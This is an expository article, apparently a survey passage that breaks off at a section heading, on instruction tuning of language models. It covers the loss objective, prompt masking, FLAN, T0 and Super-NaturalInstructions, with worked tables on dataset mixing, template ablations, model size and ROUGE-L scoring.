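# Instruction tuning of language and vision-language models

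## What instruction tuning is and what came before it

Instruction tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on many tasks, each stated in ordinary words and paired with a good response. The aim is for the model to also follow instructions that were not in its training. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* as "finetuning language models on a collection of datasets described via instructions". Their model, FLAN, was one of the first large tests of the idea. In 2022 and 2023, researchers extended the method to models that take images as well as text, and it is now a standard step in building chat assistants.

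### From continuing a text to answering a question

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text, most of it from the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

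A base model given the line "What is the capital of Australia?" may answer it, but it may equally well continue with "What is the capital of Canada? What is the capital of Brazil?", because questions on the web often appear in lists. The list is a valid continuation, and pretraining only trains the model to continue text. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, call this a fundamental mismatch between the pretraining objective and the goal of following instructions.

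An instruction-tuning example that trains the opposite behavior could pair the instruction "What is the capital of Australia?" with the response "It is Canberra.", followed by a special token that marks the end of the response. This token teaches the model to stop after the answer instead of going on to write about Canada.

### The training objective

Instruction tuning is one use of supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of a model to reproduce given target responses. Call the instruction x and the tokens of the response y₁ to yₙ. Training changes the parameters so as to maximise

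log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the instruction and all the correct tokens before it. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is this sum with its sign reversed. The response about Canberra has five tokens if the end marker counts as one. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

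| Response token | Probability before tuning | Log | Probability after tuning | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| is | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| Canberra | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| end marker | 0.20 | −1.609 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Sum | | −4.934 | | −1.075 |

The loss falls from 4.934 to 1.075, so the probability of the whole response rises from 0.7 percent to 34 percent. Most of the gain in this made-up case comes from the first token and the end marker, which start and stop the answer, while "Canberra" was already fairly likely. Researchers still argue about whether real tuning also changes mainly the form of answers and adds little knowledge.

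The loss for a whole dataset is usually summed over all responses and divided by the total number of response tokens, as Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, a survey of the field. Every response token then counts equally, so a 500-token essay contributes a hundred times as many terms as the answer about Canberra.

The loss excludes the instruction tokens. The model still uses them as context, since every probability above depends on x, but it isn't trained to predict them. Programmers implement this with a mask. In the formula of *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023), each token's log-probability is multiplied by 1 if the token belongs to a response and 0 if it belongs to the input. In a conversation with several turns, only the assistant's turns count towards the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same convention for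 the usual reason, which is that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

That reason is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than the convention's popularity suggests. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed including the instruction tokens in the loss too, leaving out only the fixed formatting tokens around them. Chatterjee and colleagues write that this helps when prompts are long and responses short, or when training examples are few. They then ran a broader test, training 525 models across five base models, three datasets and 35 weightings of prompt and response tokens. The standard weighting (zero for the prompt, one for the response) never gave the best average score, and the best weighting beat it by about 6.55 percent on average.

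This result is weaker than it sounds because it compares one fixed weighting with the best of 35, chosen using the same benchmark scores that are reported. Almost any single weighting would lose that comparison. The gain was under 5 percent in nine of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. It was over 10 percent in the other six, which is harder to attribute to selection. Masking the instruction seems to be a reasonable default, but nobody has shown that it is optimal.

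### Three ways of adapting a model

Suppose a company wants a base model to sort customer complaints by department. The older approach is to fine-tune the model on that one task, using complaints labeled with the right department. Brown and colleagues estimate that this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The resulting model is often very accurate, but it is specialized for sorting complaints, so the next task needs a new dataset and another round of training. If the training data is narrow, the model may also learn an accidental pattern in the examples and fail when that pattern is absent.

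Prompting puts the task in the input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, the input describes the task but gives no examples. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples. GPT-3 was usually given 10 to 100, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. The company needs hardly any data, but it has to send the examples with every new complaint because the model retains nothing from them.

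Like fine-tuning on a single task, instruction tuning changes the model's parameters, but it does so once and on many tasks. After that, the user only writes a prompt, ideally without examples, even for a task such as sorting complaints that never appeared in the training data. The hope is that a model trained to translate and summarise on request will learn to follow instructions more generally.

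Instruction tuning usually comes after pretraining and before two other stages, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Instruction tuning comes first because a reward can only reinforce good responses if the model already produces some. The instruction-tuned model that the later stages start from also seems to matter. Chatterjee and colleagues ran preference tuning on each of their 525 models, with about 60,000 pairs of responses, and found that the gains from a better weighting during instruction tuning carried over.

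### Precursors, 2018 to 2020

Researchers were telling models their tasks in words before the term "instruction tuning" existed. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, recast ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, as question answering. Each example had a context, a question and an answer, and the question described the task, such as "What is the translation from English to German?" Earlier models usually had the task built into their design. McCann and colleagues hoped that a model trained their way could take on completely new tasks from descriptions of them.

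Their results were more modest. Their model scored 62 percent on an unseen dataset of sentence pairs, choosing among three labels for whether one sentence follows from the other, but its training had included another dataset for the same task. It also scored 82.1 percent on Amazon reviews and 80.8 percent on Yelp reviews, after learning sentiment from film reviews. For new tasks, such as translation into Czech, they fine-tuned the model again. In one small result that foreshadowed instruction tuning, performance dropped only a little when they replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", so the model was making some use of the wording.

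Google's T5 model kept the idea of a single format for every task but dropped the question format. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) gave every task text as input and text as output, and used the same loss throughout. A short prefix named the task, so "translate English to German: That is good." had the target "Das ist gut." The prefix was closer to a label than to an instruction, and they reported that its exact wording had limited impact. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a single training run on the whole mixture of tasks scored 67.30, compared with 71.36 for pretraining followed by separate fine-tuning. They also tried leaving one task out of the mixture and then fine-tuning on it, which gave results about as good as the baseline. They did not examine whether the model could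 do the missing task from a description alone.

*UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) trained T5 only on question answering, using eight datasets in four formats: copying an answer from a passage, writing one freely, multiple choice, and yes or no. All the examples were plain text with no prefix, so the model had to infer the answer format from the question. The paper evaluated the model on 20 datasets. On 12 test sets absent from training, it averaged 60.7, against 45.8 for the best model trained on a single format.

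They also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see what it contributed. When they dropped BoolQ, the only yes-or-no dataset in the training mixture, the score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Random guessing between yes and no would have scored about 50, so the model had most likely stopped answering yes or no at all, though it may still have understood something of the passage. The model generalised well to new datasets but hardly at all to a form of answer missing from training.

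GPT-3 came at the problem from the other side, with no task training whatever. Brown and colleagues gave it tasks purely as prompts, and with worked examples it sometimes matched fine-tuned models. Without them it was often much worse. On three sets of factual questions, with no source text to consult, its accuracy was:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 29.9 |
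| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 41.5 |

A few dozen solved examples can hardly supply the facts needed to answer thousands of other questions, so a good part of the 27 points gained on WebQuestions must come from knowledge that the base model already had but did not use. Brown and colleagues describe a clear case in LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the input shows that exactly one word is wanted, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations that would be good text. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised accuracy from 76.2 to 86.4 percent, although a single example lowered it to 72.5. Wei and colleagues suspected that models generally do worse without examples because a bare instruction looks unlike most pretraining text. If that is right, training on bare instructions should close much of the gap between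 results with and without examples.

### Two measures of generality

One of the two main ways researchers test whether instruction tuning has worked is to measure generalisation to held-out tasks. They keep a whole kind of task out of training, then give the model that task with only an instruction and count correct answers. How much such a test proves depends on the definition of "held out". *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), the T0 paper, distinguishes held-out tasks from held-out datasets and puts UnifiedQA in the second category. By that standard, judging Yelp reviews tested the film-review model on a new dataset but not on a new task.

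The other measure is the quality of answers to open requests, such as "Write a polite letter to my landlord about the broken heating." These requests have no answer key, so people or a model judge (a language model that grades answers) compare the responses. AlpacaEval, a common test of this type, uses a model judge to measure how often a model's answers to 805 prompts beat those of a fixed reference model.

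A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, partly because of its training data. None of the datasets that went into UnifiedQA had target answers averaging more than seven tokens. A model trained on such short answers may classify sentences very well and still reply to the request for a letter with a phrase. Multiple-choice tests can hide this weakness because evaluators often just compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, as Brown and colleagues did, so the model never has to write anything.

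A judge can also miss errors that an accuracy test would catch. Training on long, well-organised responses teaches a model to produce more of them, and a judge may prefer a fluent answer without noticing that its central claim is false. The best training settings can also differ between the two measures. In experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues, the best weight on prompt tokens averaged 0.17 for BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test scored by exact match, and 0.36 for AlpacaEval.

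## FLAN and T0: the first large experiments, 2021

Google published FLAN in September 2021. T0 followed in October from BigScience, an open research project started by Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face. Both teams measured generality by accuracy on held-out tasks. They made their training data from labeled datasets that other researchers had built for other purposes, and both found that tuning on it improved accuracy on the held-out tasks. They disagreed about how large a model has to be for this to work, and about whether wording the same task in many ways helps.

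### From dataset to instruction

Writing a large instruction dataset from scratch would have cost too much, so Wei and colleagues converted 62 existing datasets. They sorted these by type of task into twelve clusters, including translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates by hand, each a sentence pattern with slots for the fields of a dataset example.

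An inference example has three fields. Suppose the premise is "The museum closed at noon on Monday because of the storm", the hypothesis is "The museum was open all day on Monday", and the label is "contradiction". One of FLAN's templates would turn this invented example into:

> The museum closed at noon on Monday because of the storm.
>
> Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "The museum was open all day on Monday"?
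>
> OPTIONS:
> - Yes
> - It's impossible to say
> - No

The target response is "No". With another template, the model must say whether the premise in the same pair entails the hypothesis. Each training example gets one of the ten templates at random. Up to three of the ten reverse the task. For film reviews labeled positive or negative, a reversed template has the model write a review, so a classification dataset also gives some practice in writing.

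The OPTIONS list gives the model the words to use in its answer. This solves a problem with Brown and colleagues' scoring method, which compared the probabilities of fixed answers such as "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "certainly" 0.15, "it does" 0.15 and "no" 0.30. The affirmative answers total 0.50, but the method picks "no" because it counts only the 0.20 for "yes".

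An untuned model can do little with such inputs. When Wei and colleagues asked FLAN's base model to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". They therefore tested the base model with the prompts that Brown and colleagues had written for GPT-3, which look more like ordinary text for a model to continue. This choice matters when comparing the two teams' conflicting results on small models.

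### Mixing datasets of unequal size

The datasets differed enormously in size. CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, has 250 training examples, while one part of another, ANLI, has 100,459. If training drew at random from the pooled examples, the model would hardly ever see the small datasets. Wei and colleagues kept at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and then sampled the datasets in proportion to their size, but counted none as larger than 3,000. If dataset i has nᵢ examples, its share of the training data is

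min(nᵢ, 3,000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3,000)

With three datasets of 500, 3,000 and 30,000 examples, the counted sizes add up to 6,500:

| Examples | Share without a cap | Counted size | Share with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5% | 500 | 7.7% |
| 3,000 | 9.0% | 3,000 | 46.2% |
| 30,000 | 89.6% | 3,000 | 46.2% |

Under the cap, all 30,000 examples stay in the pool, but each is sampled a tenth as often as an example from the middle dataset. T0 used a much looser cap of 500,000 examples, divided by the number of templates. None of these three datasets would reach it, so the largest would keep its 90 percent share.

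Neither team tested its cap, but Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested the balance between data sources in *The Flan Collection*, a follow-up from Google with many more tasks. When they removed their balancing, a 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.3 to 45.4 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 26.2 to 15.1 on BIG-Bench Hard. They had set the mixing weights partly by intuition, so better ones may exist.

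### A separate model for each held-out cluster

Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset from the same task cluster. To test natural language inference, they trained a model on the other clusters except paraphrase detection, which they left out because two sentences that paraphrase each other also entail each other. To test translation, they trained another model without translation datasets. FLAN is therefore a family of models, one for each cluster under test.

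Each FLAN model started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters that Google pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens. LaMDA-PT is a decoder-only model, like GPT-3. It processes the instruction and response as a single sequence and predicts each token using only the tokens before it. Instruction tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the number used in pretraining. It took around 60 hours on 128 processor cores.

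### What FLAN gained

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 datasets it also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given worked examples. These counts use whichever template did best on a small labeled validation set, so FLAN's results aren't strictly zero-shot. But GPT-3 had a similar advantage, because Brown and colleagues tuned its prompts by hand to get the best performance (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*).

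GPT-3 and FLAN also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT says more about instruction tuning. Translation gives the clearest result. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and FLAN's are averages over several templates:

| Translation | Base model, no examples | Base model, five examples | FLAN, no examples |
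|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| English to German | 7.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |

This FLAN model had no translation data in its instruction tuning. Tuning on other tasks improved its translation about as much as five worked examples improved the base model's, except when translating into Romanian. As with GPT-3's factual knowledge, the base model must already have had the ability, and tuning made it translate on request. This strongly supports Wei and colleagues' suspicion about bare instructions.

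FLAN still did better with examples on some tasks. On Natural Questions, where GPT-3 had also needed examples, FLAN scored 18.6 without examples, up from the base model's 3.2, and 27.2 with them. FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when Wei and colleagues asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

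Instruction tuning helped least on tasks phrased as sentence completion. Wei and colleagues report that FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, it scored 56.4 against the base model's 57.0. Wei and colleagues suggest that an instruction is redundant when the task is already to continue a text. This doesn't fully account for the results, because the score on StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a story, rose from 79.5 to 92.2.

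The T0 team later tested this explanation on their own model, which was also weak on HellaSwag. Removing the instruction from the prompt raised its median score from 33.65 to 57.93, about the same as FLAN's. The same change made no real difference on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The explanation seems right for HellaSwag but wrong, or at least incomplete, for Winogrande.

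### FLAN's three ablations

Wei and colleagues first varied the number of clusters. They held out inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions, and trained on one to seven of the remaining clusters, adding those with the most datasets first. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the gain came from variety rather than longer training.

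It's less clear what kind of variety helped, because each new cluster also added new datasets. A second experiment kept all seven clusters and changed the number of datasets in each. Going from one dataset per cluster to as many as four improved the average by almost 10 percent, so extra datasets help even when they add no new type of task. Wei and colleagues note that neither experiment shows which clusters contribute the most, since they added the clusters in only one order.

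The second ablation varied model size, with the same three clusters held out. Instruction tuning clearly helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but it lowered performance on held-out tasks at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it used only one family of models and one choice of held-out clusters. One of the three clusters was commonsense reasoning, where even the largest model gained little.

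The last ablation removed the instructions to test whether training on many tasks would be enough by itself. One model was trained on only inputs and outputs, so a translation example was just an English sentence and its French version. Another was trained with the name of the task and dataset before each input, much like T5's prefixes. The scores below are averages over four held-out clusters. The base model's figure is the average of its published scores on the same datasets.

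| Input during tuning | Input at test time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning (base model) | GPT-3's prompts | 38.5 |
| Example only | Instruction | 37.3 |
| Dataset name and example | Instruction | 46.6 |
| Dataset name and example | Dataset name | 47.0 |
| Instruction and example | Instruction | 55.2 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are crucial, but the table supports a slightly weaker claim. Training on many tasks with nothing to tell them apart did not help, but adding just the dataset name gave about half the gain of full instructions. The comparison is also a little unfair to the alternatives. Two of them were tested on a type of input that was absent from their training, and the third relied on the names of unfamiliar datasets, which give a model very little information.

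No model in this experiment received a wrong or misleading instruction, so the result can't show whether FLAN used the meaning of the instructions or only recognised a familiar kind of request. Later work with Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks, examined this question.

### T0: one smaller model, many authors

T0 has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth of FLAN's 137 billion. Unlike FLAN, it is an encoder-decoder model, built on T5. The encoder reads the whole input, and each input token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The decoder then writes the response. T5 was also pretrained differently from FLAN's base model, using a method called masked language modeling. Google removed short spans from one trillion tokens of web text and trained T5 to fill them in. Another 100 billion tokens of ordinary next-token training followed, to make it better at producing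 text.

The BigScience researchers put out an open call for templates, which they called prompts. They built a tool that let contributors browse a dataset, write a template with named slots, and immediately see it filled in with a real example. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries took part. A template had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, and the organisers encouraged variety beyond that. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether to merge two posts. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts or P3, held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets when *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* came out. The researchers trained the main T0 model on 39 of those datasets.

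Unlike Wei and colleagues, the T0 team held out several tasks from a single model: inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. This is closer to how people use such models, since a user applies the same model to every new task. The T0 team also scored more strictly, reporting the median over all templates for a dataset and never using test-task examples to choose the best template.

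T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, with a sixteenth of the parameters. The exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande. The table shows five of the datasets, with the scores of both tuned models averaged over their templates:

| Dataset | Guessing | FLAN's base | FLAN | T0's base | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 50 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 53.0 | 80.8 | 63.5 |
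| CommitmentBank (inference) | 33 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 34.3 | 70.1 | 46.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 (inference) | 33 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 41.3 | 34.5 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 50 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 48.2 | 92.4 | 83.2 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 50 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 59.9 | 70.2 |

T0 and FLAN have similar scores in most rows, but their base models' scores were far apart. T0's base model scored at or near chance on all five datasets.

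GPT-3's scores also depend heavily on its prompts. The T0 team ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten of their own templates, one of which was identical to Brown and colleagues' prompt. That template scored 58.8, while the other nine scored close to chance, and the median for the set was about 53. Comparing GPT-3's published 63.5 with T0's score therefore probably means comparing a best case with a typical one.

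### Do more templates help?

Wei and colleagues had expected ten templates per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to one wording. But when they compared 1, 4 and 10 templates, the number of templates made very little difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four. They suggest that models as large as theirs may not easily overfit to a single task.

The T0 team did find that more templates helped. A single template per training dataset already gave large gains over the base model. Raising the average to 5.7 templates per dataset improved the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between templates on 7. Adding templates that reverse the task brought the average to 8.0, and both measures improved again on most datasets. The T0 team thought their templates might have helped more than FLAN's because they varied more in length and style.

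The disagreement looks smaller when the gains are compared. The eleven medians average 43.2 for the base model, 57.3 with one template, 60.0 with 5.7 templates and 62.5 with 8.0. The first template added 14 points, and the rest added about 5. The last step is also hard to count as rewording, because a template that asks for a question when given the answer is a new task. Longpre and colleagues found that removing such reversed tasks lowered their model's zero-shot score on MMLU from 50.3 to 41.7 but made no difference on tasks in the training data. If reversed tasks explain part of T0's gain, pure rewording adds only a few points, and it may benefit a model twelve times larger even less.

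Training on more datasets did not reliably make T0 less sensitive to prompt wording. The T0 team trained two further versions, on 49 and 55 datasets, and compared all three on five inference datasets that none of them had been trained on. The spread in scores between prompt templates narrowed on only one of the five from T0 to the 49-dataset version, and on two from the 49-dataset version to the 55-dataset version.

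In the full table of results, median accuracy fell on three of the five evaluation datasets at the first step, on RTE from 81.2 to 65.0, although the text reports a rise on all five at both steps. The model trained on all 55 datasets still beat the original T0 on all five. Nine of the first ten datasets added were for question answering, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of datasets from the effect of their type.

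### Does instruction tuning harm small models?

The results for smaller models are harder to reconcile. FLAN's method made a model with 8 billion parameters perform worse, while the T0 team reported gains with just 3 billion. The T0 team offered two possible reasons. Their base model was an encoder-decoder with masked pretraining, which earlier work had found to be a better starting point for fine-tuning, and, again, their templates were more diverse.

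The gains at 3 billion parameters were uneven. This model reached a median of 85.1 on StoryCloze and 64.1 on RTE, but it was at or near chance on Winogrande, HellaSwag, the word-sense task and all three rounds of ANLI. If its base model was also near chance, as the 11-billion one was, tuning could not have lowered its scores much. The T0 team also tested its base model with the same instruction-like templates as T0, whereas the FLAN team used GPT-3's prompts for its base model.

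Wang and colleagues pretrained a decoder-only model with 4.8 billion parameters and tested it before any instruction tuning. It scored 42.4 with T0's tasks and templates, where guessing gives 41.7, and 44.2 on a larger set of tasks with GPT-3-style prompts, where guessing gives 32.9. A model that starts near chance has little room to get worse, so some of the conflict between FLAN and T0 may come from the teams' different baselines.

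Wang and colleagues tested T0's first explanation by pretraining several kinds of model on the same 168 billion tokens, with about the same amount of computation, and then tuning them all on T0's data. The ordinary decoder-only model performed best before tuning, but the encoder-decoder with masked pretraining performed best afterwards, by a large margin on T0's test set. The encoder-decoder had 11 billion parameters and the decoder-only model had 4.8 billion, because an encoder-decoder needs about twice as many for the same computation, so size could account for part of its lead.

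Another of their comparisons avoids that problem. They took the decoder-only model, let each token draw on context from both sides, and gave the model 51 billion tokens of masked training before tuning. It did clearly better than the same model given 51 billion extra tokens of ordinary pretraining. This suggests that the type of pretraining matters, as the T0 team had guessed.

Later comparisons mostly found that encoder-decoders benefit more from instruction tuning than decoder-only models do. *LaMini-LM* (2023) found that they outperformed decoder-only models after tuning, especially below 500 million parameters. *Small Language Models are Good Too* (2024) compared published models on zero-shot classification and adjusted for size. Instruction tuning had a significant effect for encoder-decoders (p = 0.009) but no detectable one for decoder-only models (p = 0.67).

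In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models with 150 million to 8 billion parameters, then tuned them on Longpre and colleagues' data. The decoder-only models performed much better before tuning, but the encoder-decoder models matched or beat them afterwards. Many of the test tasks were also in the tuning data, so the results are better evidence of how well the models learn from tuning than of how well they handle new tasks.

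The second explanation has less support. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on FLAN's original data and, separately, on an extended version of P3. The model tuned on FLAN's data had a lower zero-shot score on MMLU (41.4 against 46.1) but a slightly higher score on BIG-Bench Hard (28.1 against 26.0). MMLU questions have four options, so 41.4 is well above chance. Evidently, FLAN's data and templates don't ruin a small model by themselves.

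Longpre and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that 40 tasks fill a small model's capacity. They tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. Only the smallest, T5-Small, reached its best held-out score with fewer than the full set of tasks. The next size up, with a few hundred million parameters, was still improving. All five models were encoder-decoders, so the result doesn't rule out a capacity limit in decoder-only models.

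Small decoder-only models can also benefit from instruction tuning. *Bitune* (2024) reports that Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, improved by 9.3 points on zero-shot multiple-choice tasks after tuning on roughly 10,000 examples. About 5 of those points came from ordinary instruction tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The other 4 came from the paper's own method, which adds attention in both directions. On open-ended requests, *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B did clearly better than its base model prompted with examples.

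There may still be a lower limit. *CLASS-IT* (2025) tested very small models, pretrained on about as much language as a person might encounter growing up. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then fine-tuned on a specific task, but the benefit was less apparent in zero-shot tests. Those tests mainly covered grammar and specific facts, so they may not have measured what the models had learned about conversation.

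The T0 team's first explanation therefore still explains which models gain most, but not why FLAN's smaller models got worse. Gemma-2B is also small and decoder-only, and it didn't lose accuracy, so those two traits alone aren't enough to cause harm. None of these studies repeated FLAN's 8-billion-parameter run with only one factor changed, so the cause is still unknown. One possible cause that neither team discussed is the amount of tuning. FLAN's models were tuned on about 246 million tokens, while Wang and colleagues, following T0's recipe, used 13 billion, roughly fifty times as many.

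## Super-NaturalInstructions: more tasks, and whether models read the instruction

FLAN's experiments left open how far more training tasks would help and whether a tuned model uses the meaning of its instructions. Researchers studied both questions with *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a much larger public collection built from the earlier Natural Instructions. It expanded the collection from 61 tasks of six types to 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with about 5 million examples.

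### What a task looks like

Eighty-eight people contributed tasks, some answering a public call and some as students doing coursework. They adapted existing datasets, reused intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects (such as rating the quality of a question), and invented small synthetic tasks such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. One or two other contributors reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds. Crowdworkers then commented on the English instructions.

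Every task has a definition, positive examples with correct outputs, and negative examples with wrong ones, each with a short explanation. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's instructions and 134 for Natural Instructions, which also had separate fields for warnings and things to avoid. This is one of the word-analogy tasks, with its definition shortened:

| Part | Content |
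|---|---|
| Definition | The input pairs an action with a tool for it, then names a second action. Replace the question mark with a suitable tool. |
| Positive example | "eat : fork. cook : ?" Output: "pan" |
| Negative example | "dig : shovel. wash : ?" Output: "sink" (wrong, because a sink is not a tool for washing) |
| Example to solve | "cut : knife. wash : ?" Accepted: soap, washcloth, detergent, rag |

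### Training and test tasks

For testing, Wang and colleagues set aside 12 whole categories, including textual entailment (another name for natural language inference), title generation and grammar correction. These contain 154 tasks, 119 in English and 35 in other languages.

Holding out categories doesn't fully separate training from testing, because contributors often made several tasks from one dataset. A model could train on writing questions about a set of passages and then be tested on whether questions about the same passages are answerable. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, leaving 757 training tasks in the English track.

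Super-NaturalInstructions tuned T5 on its tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct. The model's standard prompt contains the task definition and two positive examples, so the main results are few-shot, unlike those of FLAN and T0.

### Scoring with ROUGE-L

The test tasks range from choosing a label to writing a title, and Wang and colleagues wanted one score for all of them. They used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's output and the reference answer, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the output m and the reference n, the usual balanced form of the score is

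100 × 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference is "The museum closed early because of the storm", which has eight words:

| Output | m | L | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum closed because of a storm | 7 | 6 | 80.0 |
| The museum opened early because of the storm | 8 | 7 | 87.5 |
| Bad weather forced the museum to shut | 7 | 2 | 26.7 |

The second output gets the highest score even though it contradicts the reference, and the third gets the lowest even though it is a fair paraphrase. Copying the input can also score well on tasks such as grammar correction, where the right output differs from the input by a word or two. The problem mostly disappears for one-word labels, which either match or don't. Wang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L tracked human ratings very closely when they compared whole systems, but this is weak evidence that it scores individual answers accurately.

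On the English test tasks, the scores were:

| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the output of an example in the prompt | none | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 fine-tuned on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

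Unlike the other models, Tk-Instruct had trained on prompts laid out exactly like the test prompts. This difference explains part of T0's low score, because T0 often failed to answer in the expected form. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that only 65 percent of T0's answers on classification tasks were valid labels. When they restricted it to valid labels, its accuracy rose from 34 to 51 percent, above the 47 percent of a small Tk-Instruct under the same restriction.

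### Tasks, examples per task and model size

Wang and colleagues next varied three quantities one at a time, using a T5 model with 3 billion parameters except when they varied model size. Adding examples per task stopped improving performance first, at 64 per task (about 48,000 in total), although the average task in the collection has about 3,100.

Scores kept rising as training tasks were added, up to the full 757. The 3-billion-parameter T5 model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, or about 2.3 points for each doubling. Larger models also scored higher. When trained on all the tasks, T5 scored 48.0 at 770 million parameters, 54.3 at 3 billion and 62.0 at 11 billion. The 770-million-parameter model trained on 757 tasks did about as well as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128.

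Adding tasks also adds examples and training steps. But extra examples made no difference past 64 per task, so the gain most likely came from the new tasks. Since Wang and colleagues drew the tasks at random, a larger sample also tended to cover more task types. The experiment doesn't show whether 700 tasks of ten types would have worked as well as 700 tasks of sixty types.

The figure of 64 also depends on how the model is trained. Kung and Peng found that 200 or more examples per task helped when they used larger batches and six passes through the data instead of two. Their 770-million-parameter model reached 52.8, nearly matching Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model. They changed several settings together, so the extra examples may explain only part of the improvement. Their best result came with 200 examples rather than 800, which suggests that performance still levels off,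 but at more than 64 examples per task.

### Which parts of the instruction helped

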